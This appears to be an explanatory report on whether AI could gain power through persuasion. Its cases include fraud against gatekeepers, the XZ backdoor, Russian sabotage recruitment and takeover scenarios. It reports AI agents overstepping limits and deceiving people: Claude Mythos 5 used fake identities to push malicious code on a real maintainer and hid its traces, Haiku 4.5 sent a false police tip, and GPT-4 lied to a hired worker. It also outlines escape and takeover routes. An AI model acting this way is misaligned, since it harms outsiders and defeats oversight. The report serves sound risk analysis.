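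Many voters also wanted such a candidate. In May 2025, with Georgescu barred from standing and the authorities watching closely, the nationalist George Simion won about 41% of the first-round vote. Anger at the annulment may have increased his share, so the result does not show how Georgescu would have done without TikTok.

The court's decision had a much more certain effect, since it threw out more than nine million votes. The judges had little time, because if they had waited for a full investigation, Georgescu might have become president, which would have been even harder to reverse. Dan's office now concedes that the evidence was incomplete because there was "insufficient time for a thorough verification", but says later checks have supported the ruling. *The Venice Commission and the Romanian elections* (Radio Romania International, 2025) reports that the commission, a European body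 of constitutional experts, advised courts not to annul elections solely on classified information.

The dispute continues. In July 2026, after 600 complaints, prosecutors opened a criminal case about the annulment itself, according to Marin's *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal* (2026).

Someone who wanted to stop a candidate could exploit this kind of reaction. An AI, for example, might run obviously fake accounts supporting the candidate and let the security services discover them. There is no evidence that anyone did this to Georgescu. It would also be hard to get the same ruling with fake accounts alone, because the Romanian court relied on unlabelled advertising and on Georgescu's own claim to have spent nothing.

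## Deceiving people who control money or access

A gatekeeper is someone who can release money, grant access or authorize force with a single decision. The Romanian judges were gatekeepers, and so are the accounts clerk who can send a company's money abroad and the volunteer who approves changes to software that runs on millions of computers. Gatekeepers act on messages every day, and anyone who deceives one of them does not need to deceive many people.

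### Business email compromise

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as someone an employee would normally obey or pay, such as a director or supplier, and asks for a transfer to an account the criminal controls. An authorised employee then makes the payment through the company's own bank, so it can look like a routine one.

Victims reported losing $3 billion this way in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Only investment fraud cost more, at $8.6 billion. Trendflows, a technology site, reports 24,768 complaints, up from 21,442 the year before, which makes the average loss about $123,000. CyberScoop reports that victims sent most of the money by wire transfer.

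These figures cover only what victims chose to report. Some companies keep quiet to protect their reputation, so the true losses may be higher. They may also be lower, because victims estimate their own losses and sometimes get money back. In 2024 an FBI team that asks banks to stop suspicious transfers secured holds on about two-thirds of the money in the cases it handled. A few very large thefts can also pull the average far above what a typical victim loses. The category includes cases in which criminals first broke into a real mailbox, so not all of the losses came from communication alone. Nobody counts the failed attempts, so the $3 billion in losses can't be used to calculate a success rate.

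AI's share of losses from business email compromise is uncertain. The FBI's annual report first covered AI separately in its 2025 edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the totals for all AI-enabled fraud as 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million. Business email compromise with a confirmed link to AI accounted for just over $30 million, according to Trendflows, or about 1% of that crime's losses. This is surely an undercount, since victims can seldom tell whether AI wrote an email. Still, reported losses from business email compromise were already $2.7 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Losses grew about 11% over the next three years, which does not suggest that easily produced, fluent text has transformed the crime.

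### The Arup video call

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. The employee was suspicious, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other people. CNN's account, quoted in the design magazine Dezeen, says the others "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized". Fortune (2024) reports that he put his doubts aside and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transactions.

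The money went to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, according to the law firm Stewarts, and the employee discovered the fraud when he contacted Arup's headquarters. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that the whole sum was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January. There is no public record of Arup recovering the money. ETC Journal (2025) found that the authorities had still not named or sentenced anyone by August 2025.

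The employee had in effect checked the suspicious message by speaking to its supposed sender, as security advisers often recommend. The check failed because the fraudsters had supplied the call as well as the message. The people on screen seemed to confirm one another's statements, but all of that evidence came from the fraudsters. He later contacted headquarters himself and immediately learned of the fraud.

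Frauds of this kind were rare at the time. Hong Kong police told the South China Morning Post that they had not seen a fake video conference in such a scheme before. The city's security chief later counted three deepfake video scams since 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year*, and one was a loan fraud worth only HK$200,000. The Arup case became famous because of the sum, so it shows how much one deceived employee can cost a company, but not how often such calls work.

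The fraud also needed someone to control five bank accounts and move the money on before the banks could freeze it. An AI that could only send messages would have to find people to do that for it.

### A trusted volunteer who did not exist

Gaining lasting access can take much longer than stealing one large sum. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program installed on most computers that run Linux. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending in improvements in late 2021. In 2022, several other accounts, which nobody has since matched to real people, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that personal difficulties had held him back and that the project was an unpaid hobby.

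By early 2023, Jia Tan could publish new versions of the program. In February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, Jia Tan released one with a hidden backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key take control of affected computers.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor about five weeks later. He was measuring a database's performance when he noticed that remote logins were taking half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the stable versions that most organisations use.

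Nobody has established who Jia Tan was. Many security experts suspect a government, mainly because so few others would have the patience. Most of what Jia Tan did in those two years was useful work, and reliability seems to have mattered much more than eloquence. An AI could be patiently helpful under many identities at once, but it would need to write good code as well as good messages, and planting a backdoor is a cyberattack rather than a form of communication.

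The way the case ended is not very reassuring, because Freund found the backdoor by following up a technical fault, not by doubting Jia Tan's identity. No rule required anybody to check that identity. Freund said afterwards that the discovery had depended on a lot of coincidences. A faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer, and there could be others like it.

Such deception can also fail. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript software projects, said it had received a series of similar messages urging it to make strangers the maintainers of one of its projects. It gave none of the strangers access.

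### Experiments with deceptive messages

Researchers test this kind of deception by sending people harmless imitation phishing emails. They usually measure the share of recipients who click the link.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people. A generic email drew clicks from 12% of recipients. Emails that human experts tailored to each recipient drew clicks from 54%, as did emails that an AI researched and wrote by itself. When a person corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

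Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points between the AI and the experts. The participants had also volunteered for a study and may have been less wary than they would be at work. The experiment is good evidence that tailored messages work better than generic ones, and it suggests that AI removes most of the labour of tailoring.

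Success rates in other settings are much lower. In 2025 Heiding and reporters from Reuters sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. That test had no human-written emails for comparison. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, compared AI with its own human experts in simulated attacks on its customers' employees. In 2023 the AI fooled 2.9% of recipients and the humans 4.2%. By March 2025 the AI fooled 2.8% and the humans 2.3%. Hoxhunt profits from alarm about phishing, but even in its figures the AI's rate hardly changed, and the AI moved ahead partly because the human experts' emails had become less successful.

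A message's subject can matter far more than who writes it. In a 2025 study at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Fewer than 2% clicked on a request to update a password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. Trained employees were only 1.7 percentage points less likely to fall for the emails than untrained ones. More than half the staff clicked at least once.

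A click is also a much smaller step than a payment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gilad Gressel and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing how trust builds slowly. In the study, 22 people exchanged messages over a week with partners who were either human or AI. At the end, 46% complied with a request from the AI, compared with 18% for the human operators. With so few participants, the difference comes down to a handful of decisions. The result does fit the XZ case in one respect, since a machine can sustain patience and steady attention more easily than a person can.

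None of these experiments involved asking an official to release a large sum of money, and ethics boards would probably reject one that did. The success rate against a gatekeeper who has authority, training and something to lose is therefore unknown.

### Fake accounts and a software maintainer

In July 2026 an AI system tried to deceive a gatekeeper without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was using a hacking challenge to measure how well several models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, turned instead to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

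The agent submitted a malicious change to the project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it researched the people who maintained the software, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages directly to real people. The methods resemble those of the XZ case, but the episode lasted at most four days, from 25 to 28 July.

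The attempt failed because the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but warned that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people's vigilance.

The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. These mistakes don't fully explain the behaviour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that agents also exceeded their instructions in some runs where they could have solved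 the task as intended.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs it reviewed across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

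#### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe this, the incident would be a misunderstanding rather than an attempt to deceive a real person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this question for AISI by replaying the scenario with a simulated internet. The researchers started the model from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

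With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. The model also gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often pointed to a project file meant for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have that file too. All the clearly invalid reasons favoured the conclusion that let it continue the task, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this was a form of motivated reasoning.

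They then built 100 new simulated scenarios and tested eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% or lower for the other six models, and 1% or lower for Claude models released after Mythos 5. The tests did not measure how often these attempts would have fooled anyone.

The improvement in newer Claude models is encouraging but hard to interpret, because they also recognised more often that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might behave better, or at least differently, on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

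The model was apparently trying to finish an assigned task, and there is no sign that it wanted influence for its own sake. This makes little difference to the maintainer. An AI can deceive gatekeepers without planning to gain power if deception looks like the easiest way to complete a difficult job. When Mythos 5 gave up an attack in the simulations, the reason it stated was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account, rather than an ethical objection.

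### A false tip to the police

The second incident of July 2026 was much simpler. Anthropic had assigned a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Late on 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips from the public. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect, as Anthropic acknowledged in passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

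Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A person would probably have seen that a false witness statement in a murder case was destructive, but the model did not apply the rule that way. Nothing in the episode suggests that the model was trying to influence the investigation.

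The police system flagged the tip as spam, and no detective investigated it. Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days, until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable and, in a statement reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), pointed out that such cases involve grieving families.

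Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip as one of several kinds of unintended action that had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the security incidents the company had disclosed earlier. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. The tip might have had more impact if it had named somebody or given detectives a detail to follow up.

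### The chance of success and the chance of a report

An attempt to deceive a gatekeeper can succeed, fail without being reported, or be reported. For ordinary phishing, reports are more common than successes. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that about 20% of people who received a simulated phishing email reported it, roughly seven times Hoxhunt's 2.8% success rate. This ratio is approximate because the two figures come from different companies and groups of employees. With the 54% success rate that Heiding and colleagues found for tailored emails, success would be more likely than a report.

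Targeting fewer people also lowers the chance that someone will report the deception. If 20% of people report a suspicious message and each decides independently, a message to 50 employees will almost certainly be reported, and the security team can then warn everyone else. A message to one person has an 80% chance of going unreported. The Arup fraudsters concentrated on a single employee and told him the matter was confidential, which discouraged him from mentioning it to anyone who might have been suspicious. The agent in the AISI test, by contrast, had to submit its code in public, where strangers could examine it.

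#### Why a phone call works

Most of these frauds depend on controlling everything the target sees. An employee can break that control by calling back on a number from the company's own records, not one from the message. The real chief financial officer will not know about the request, however persuasive it was. A personal question can also expose the fraud. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive who doubted a caller imitating the company's chief executive asked for the title of a book that the chief executive had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

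A second signature protects money when the second signer checks the evidence separately, because a fraudulent request must then fool two people. If a request would fool one official in ten, the chance of fooling two who judge it independently is 1 in 100. But if the second official signs because a trusted colleague already has, or watches the same fake video call, the chance stays close to 1 in 10.

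These checks are practical for large payments, where a five-minute call might save millions, but not for every small invoice. They would not have stopped Jia Tan either, because a call would have reached whoever was using the name, and there was no employer or earlier acquaintance to ask. When somebody earns trust under an invented name instead of borrowing a real person's, the remaining protection is to check the work, as Freund did by accident and the GitHub maintainer did on purpose.

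#### What a report leads to

Human fraudsters often lose little when a target reports them. Nobody is known to have gone to prison for the Arup fraud, and a fraudster who fails can try again under another name. An AI that runs on its developer's computers is in a weaker position because the developer can read its records and switch it off. AISI stopped every run of the test within an hour of the alert in July.

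However, AISI's security team acted on an alert from its own monitoring, which had detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and not on the maintainer's refusal. The maintainer saw only a set of suspicious accounts, and blocking them would not have stopped the agent from opening more. One agent had left public notes explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents in the same test found and followed them. A report restrains an AI only if it reaches someone who can connect the fake names to the system behind them. In Philadelphia, nobody made a report, because the spam filter stopped the tip before anyone read it.

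## Recruiting people to carry out physical acts

A clerk who pays a false invoice is doing ordinary work, but some plans would need people to do things outside any normal job, such as burning down a warehouse or carrying a stranger's parcel across a border. An actor can try to arrange such acts remotely with messages and offers of money, as Russia has done on a large scale since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

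European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officers after the invasion, and Russia began to outsource more of its operations, as Sahuquillo reports in *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (2026). Its recruiters offer strangers paid tasks online, often through Telegram. Russia denies any involvement. The campaign is the closest state precedent for an AI that recruits people remotely, although Russia also has money, intelligence officers and territory where European police cannot make arrests.

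### A warehouse in London

On the night of 20 March 2024, a fire in Leyton, east London, damaged two warehouses whose tenants shipped goods to Ukraine, including Starlink satellite equipment. The judge in the Central Criminal Court case *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (2025) put the total damage at about £1.3 million. The order came from the Wagner Group, a mercenary organisation under the control of the Russian state. Wagner used anonymous Telegram accounts to deal with Dylan Earl, a drug dealer in Leicester. Earl offered the job to an online contact in London, Jake Reeves, who recruited a friend, Nii Mensah. Mensah brought in two more men, one of whom knew a driver.

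The judge observed that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture". Of the five men involved in the fire who were convicted, only Earl knew its purpose at the time. Reeves later learned who was behind Earl's requests and was still willing to do more.

But the men did the job badly. One dropped a knife at the scene, and Wagner's contacts criticised the attack as clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, and Reeves and Mensah soon afterwards. The arrests ended more ambitious plans to kidnap a Russian dissident and attack his businesses. Six men went to prison, Earl for 17 years, according to the BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*.

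### An unknown client called EL

In May 2025 Roman Lavrynovych, aged 21, set three fires in north London within five days. The first destroyed a car that had belonged to the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer. The other two were at the front doors of houses, one of which was Starmer's and had members of his family upstairs. Nobody was injured. Lavrynovych was working for someone he had never met and had saved in his phone as "EL Money". According to the Central Criminal Court's *Sentencing Remarks R v Lavrynovych Ors* (2026), he neither knew nor cared whose car he was burning. The judge called him a pawn for "some unknown cause" and did not attribute the fires to any state.

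Lavrynovych had a helper at the first fire, Petro Pochynok, who did not know what he had agreed to help with. Once Pochynok understood, he filmed for two seconds, put the phone down and ran away. EL was dissatisfied with the video, and Lavrynovych received nothing.

Lavrynovych accepted the next job within days, even after the promise of money had proved empty. He had already done smaller tasks for EL, which may have made the offers seem credible. He was also sometimes too poor to eat properly, wanted to send money to his sick father in Ukraine, and had what the judge described as significantly low intellectual functioning. An AI with no money might therefore be able to persuade a desperate person to carry out more than one act, but this is a single case. Lavrynovych received seven years in prison, and Stanislav Carpiuc, who had helped recruit Pochynok and tried to collect the money, received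 two.

### How large the campaign is

By December 2025, Associated Press' *Russia is trying to overwhelm Europe with its sabotage campaign* had counted 145 incidents, ranging from vandalism and cyberattacks to explosions, that Western officials linked to Russia, its proxies or Belarus. The agency's count had passed 150 by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026).

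Two research institutes, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC, keep a separate tally that also describes the perpetrators. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, and 172 people involved in them. It includes only cases the researchers could confidently attribute to Russia. German authorities alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but rarely identified who was responsible.

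The violence has increased since then. A paper by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, found 16% more incidents in the year to September 2026 than in the year before. Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 and incidents involving explosives from 4 to 11, according to The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson made up 16% of the total, which implies about 90 incidents that year. Poland remains a main target, with at least 20 suspected attacks by early November 2026, according to Cole's *Map shows how Russia has escalated sabotage attacks on NATO this year* (2026).

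#### How many failed

*Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the ICCT and GLOBSEC tally had 110 incidents, of which perpetrators carried out 89 and authorities foiled 21. That would be a success rate of 81%, but the real rate is almost certainly lower, because intelligence services keep many foiled plots secret and nobody counts the people who ignored a recruiter or took the money and did nothing.

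Some attacks go ahead but achieve little. The Associated Press found that most known acts of sabotage did minimal damage. One man hired to burn a restaurant in Estonia set his own arm on fire, fled through three countries and ended up in custody after reaching Italy. In August 2026, an attempted drone attack on a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig airport failed. In *The GRU's dud drone*, Dobrokhotov and Grozev (2026) connect that plot to Russian military intelligence and criminals working for it.

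No institute publishes the share of recruits whom police catch. Poland's internal security service opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the previous 33 years combined, and reported 62 arrests, though not all of these cases involved sabotage. The 172 people in the ICCT data are a biased sample because investigators often trace an attack to Russia through an arrest. The data therefore omit recruits who escaped and whose fires still look like accidents.

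### Payment, deception and devotion

About 95% of the 172 had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, and ICCT found that nearly all of them, including those who sympathised with Russia, acted at least partly for money. The sums were often small. About half travelled to another country for a job, and they typically received a few hundred euros. Telegram channels that posed as British far-right groups offered £100 for a video of a mosque being vandalised and £2,500 for burning a police vehicle. Recruits often began with trivial tasks, and the work became more serious and better paid over time.

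Deception can hide who wants an act done or what the act is. Hiding the client seems easy, since the men who burned the Leyton warehouse did not need to know who wanted it burned. Hiding the nature of the act is harder if it becomes obvious on the spot, as it did to Pochynok. It works better when each person's part looks harmless. Some couriers may never learn what is in their parcels, according to the IISS paper. The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot* reports that the court found the organisers of one plot meant to use the parcels to explore opportunities for later sabotage.

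Recruiters have also lied about the victim. After one hired arsonist failed, Russian handlers offered a reward in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the target house. The lie exploited existing hatred, much as hate broadcasts did in places with a history of antisemitism.

Loyalty to Russia was the least common motive. ICCT identified 26 people, or 15%, with clear pro-Kremlin views, and reports that all but one knew they were serving Russian intelligence. They took on more ambitious attacks than other recruits and usually earned more, often several thousand euros. Russia didn't have to create this loyalty with messages. Some had approached Russian intelligence themselves, and Dieter S., who planned attacks on NATO bases in Germany, had fought for a pro-Russian militia a decade earlier and was still in touch with his former commander.

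There is no reliable figure for how many recruits across the whole campaign knew whom they served. Even the figure for believers is doubtful, because ICCT cites Earl's group as an example of people who knew, but the court found that the men who set the fire did not.

One remote recruiter can reach many people. UNITED24 Media's *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia* reports that a Cuban-born dance teacher living in Russia enlisted at least a dozen people for sabotage in four EU countries in 2024. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian outlet with an obvious interest in the subject.

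### AI agents that hire people

In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 persuaded a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers set up the test and used TaskRabbit on the model's behalf, and the worker only had to look at the puzzle for a few seconds.

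RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents and other software post tasks and hire people without a person operating the website. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), examined all 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, and the median price was $25 per worker. AI agents may not have chosen those tasks, since a person can also post through software or tell an agent what to post. One agent account requested an urgent physical delivery, but the researchers could not rule out that a human was behind it.

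Many people were willing to do the work. The site reported 539,000 registered workers, and the 303 tasks drew 50,953 applications. Workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every one that had used software.

Very little work seems to have resulted. Only 37 tasks were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no worker hired. About 295 of the 12,049 places offered, or 2.4%, appear to have been filled. (The paper describes the 295 as tasks rather than places, but more than half of the tasks were still open.) One of the researchers did a small job, following an Instagram page, and never received acceptance or payment. These figures come from the site's first weeks, when many people were probably only trying it out, so they are weak evidence of how reliable such hiring could become.

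About 92% of the tasks could be done remotely, which leaves roughly 25 that required someone to be in a particular place. Much of the abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar found was also digital, such as opening fraudulent accounts. Their simple screening rules flagged 52 tasks with one false positive, so a marketplace could block the most obvious abuse. Such rules would miss a harmful project that an AI had divided into tasks that are harmless on their own.

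### Money and followers for Truth Terminal

Hiring people requires money, and an AI might get it by asking. The best-known example is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher in New Zealand, launched on X in 2024. That July, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange in which the chatbot described how it would use funding.

That October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, named after the joke, and sent some to a wallet associated with the bot. Truth Terminal promoted the coin to a following that grew to about 200,000. Within weeks GOAT's total value briefly passed $1 billion, and the bot's holdings were worth more than $1 million.

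People supplied nearly everything except the text. Ayrey built the bot, reviewed its posts and controlled its wallet, while a stranger created the coin and traders supplied the money. Most of the traders were probably hoping to sell at a higher price, not to help an AI, and GOAT later lost more than 90% of its peak value. The billion dollars was the latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence, so it was never available to spend. The episode shows that an AI's messages can attract a large sum when its identity is entertaining and a speculative market is already running. There is no record of Truth Terminal asking its followers to do a difficult job, so the episode isn't evidence that they would have done one.

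### Campaigning for a chatbot

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that the company restored the model, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original X posts tagged #keep4o from the eight months around these events.

Some of the campaigners were attached to GPT-4o itself. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studied 1,482 posts and found that 402 expressed a personal bond, such as companionship. Other campaigners had practical complaints, such as losing the model without notice after building their work around it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to resist its retirement, which would make attachment a safety problem.

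Users started this campaign, and there is no evidence that GPT-4o planned it. They volunteered publicity and used their position as paying customers to put pressure on the company. The campaign took place online, and it delayed the model's retirement by six months but did not prevent it. Even so, a company reversed a decision about its own model partly because users were attached to it. A misaligned AI that had deliberately encouraged such attachment might delay its own retirement in the same way, if it was popular enough that the company feared losing customers.

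### Acting on a delusion

A few people have gone much further after long conversations with a chatbot. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot on the Replika app, which responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin. But before he created the chatbot, Chail had tried to get jobs that would bring him close to the royal family, so it encouraged a plan he already had. Police stopped him before he reached the Queen, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years.

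In a more recent case, the chatbot may have supplied the plan. In March 2026, a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot drew his son, a Florida man, into a delusion and sent him on missions. According to the suit, the son went on one mission to a site near Miami's airport, carrying knives, to intercept a truck transporting a robot. No truck came, and he killed himself a few days later. Google has said that Gemini told him it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times.

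If the allegations are accurate, a chatbot's words alone got a person to travel somewhere, armed, for a purpose the chatbot had invented. But such a person would be a poor agent, because someone who can no longer tell what is real cannot report accurately on events, adapt a plan sensibly or avoid attention for long. The chatbot also seems to have had no goal that the mission could have served.

Such cases are rare relative to the number of users, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. OpenAI estimated that month that 0.07% of those active in a given week, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures do not mean that ChatGPT caused the condition, and very few of these people would commit a crime for a chatbot.

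### Whether recruits can replace a body

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent that hires people gains all their physical abilities, such as driving, moving objects and dealing with others in person. The Russian campaign supports this for single, crude acts. Its recruits did not need to be trained, believe in the cause or meet their employer, and in Leyton they caused £1.3 million of damage after receiving an order on a screen.

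A plan that needs only one of its recruits to succeed is far more likely to work than one that needs all of them. Suppose each of ten recruits has an even chance of doing what he is told, independently of the others. The plan fails about once in 1,000 attempts if one success is enough, but works about once in 1,000 if all ten must succeed. Burning one of several warehouses is close to the first kind of plan. Building a factory or guarding a computer centre for a year is closer to the second, although an organisation can replace workers who leave and check the work of those who stay.

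Russia's choices suggest that untrained strangers are of limited use. The Polish security service reports that Russia relied mainly on one-time online recruits in 2023 but put more emphasis on organised criminal cells in 2024 and 2025, and that it prefers former soldiers and police officers. Casual recruits are still by far the largest group across Europe, according to the IISS paper, but Russian intelligence officers carry out the highly skilled operations against the most important targets. An AI that could only communicate would have no officers of its own for such operations.

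However, illegal work may be a misleading guide to what hired people can do. Companies routinely direct contractors they never meet, and the work is usually reliable because it is lawful, the pay arrives and either side can go to court. An AI with money and a company to act through could hire engineers, drivers and guards in the same way, and they would have no reason to hide or run. But it would then depend on banks, contracts and managers, which create records and give people opportunities to ask what the work is for. Paying people would also go beyond communication alone.

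Being traced is a greater danger to an AI than to Russia. When police arrest a recruit, Russia loses someone it regarded as disposable, and its recruiters stay out of reach. A developer could switch off an AI, but investigators would first have to discover that the recruit's client was an AI. The court that sentenced Lavrynovych knew his client only as "EL".

Sabotage has also brought Russia little of the influence it wanted. The campaign does tie up European troops and intelligence staff. Poland deployed 10,000 troops after explosions on a railway in November 2025, and one European intelligence chief told the Associated Press that Russian interference now takes as much of the agency's time as terrorism. But the IISS paper concludes that the attacks have not significantly reduced military aid to Ukraine. European defence spending also rose by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025, though the war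 itself probably explains most of that increase. An AI that could hire arsonists would face the same difficulty, because destroying property does not give it control over what people do.

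## What takeover scenarios based on persuasion require

In an AI takeover, an AI gains so much power that people can no longer overrule it or switch it off. That would require far more control than Russia gained from its hired arsonists. Several writers have described how communication could help an AI take over. Their scenarios differ mainly in whom the AI has to persuade: one guard, one official, the heads of a company or millions of followers.

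### Talking its way out

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to win support and escape human control. The others are improving its own intelligence, planning, hacking, developing technology and making money. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, sets out the steps of a takeover. Researchers build an AI that helps improve itself. It takes over that work and becomes far more intelligent than people. It then prepares in secret while pretending to cooperate, escapes if necessary, and acts openly.

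Persuasion matters most while the AI is preparing to take over. Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, which for manipulation would include every political party, church and advertising agency. Experiments have compared AI's persuasive ability only with that of individual people.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether a large gain in intelligence would bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent AI's advantage over people to a human's advantage over a mouse. Davis asks whether the advantage might be more like an elephant's over a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain but does not rule over mice.

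Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played the AI himself to test whether it could talk a guard into letting it out. Starting in 2002, he held text conversations with volunteers who played the guard and were confident that they would not release the AI. The guard had to keep talking for at least two hours. By his own account, Yudkowsky persuaded the guard in three of five games. He never published the conversations, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the guards.

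The volunteers also knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and risked at most some money. Intelligent prisoners speak to guards every day, and very few talk their way out. Unlike most prisoners, though, an AI could help its guards with their work for months before asking for anything.

### Many copies with human helpers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AIs would not need superpowers to defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that a company that had just trained the first AI with human-level abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That number is equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

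In this scenario, the copies recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or a promise of good treatment once AIs are in charge. The allies rent servers and buy property, which gives the AIs a base that legally belongs to people. From there the copies make money, recruit more allies and develop weapons, until governments hesitate to attack them. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

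The argument assumes that AIs all over the world cooperate against people. If they didn't, governments could use other AIs to find the base. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* also doubts that companies could manage hundreds of millions of new workers within about a year, but considers a takeover plausible with fewer. Only the recruiting is strictly communication, since the copies also trade, break into computers and build things.

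### Ideologies and movements

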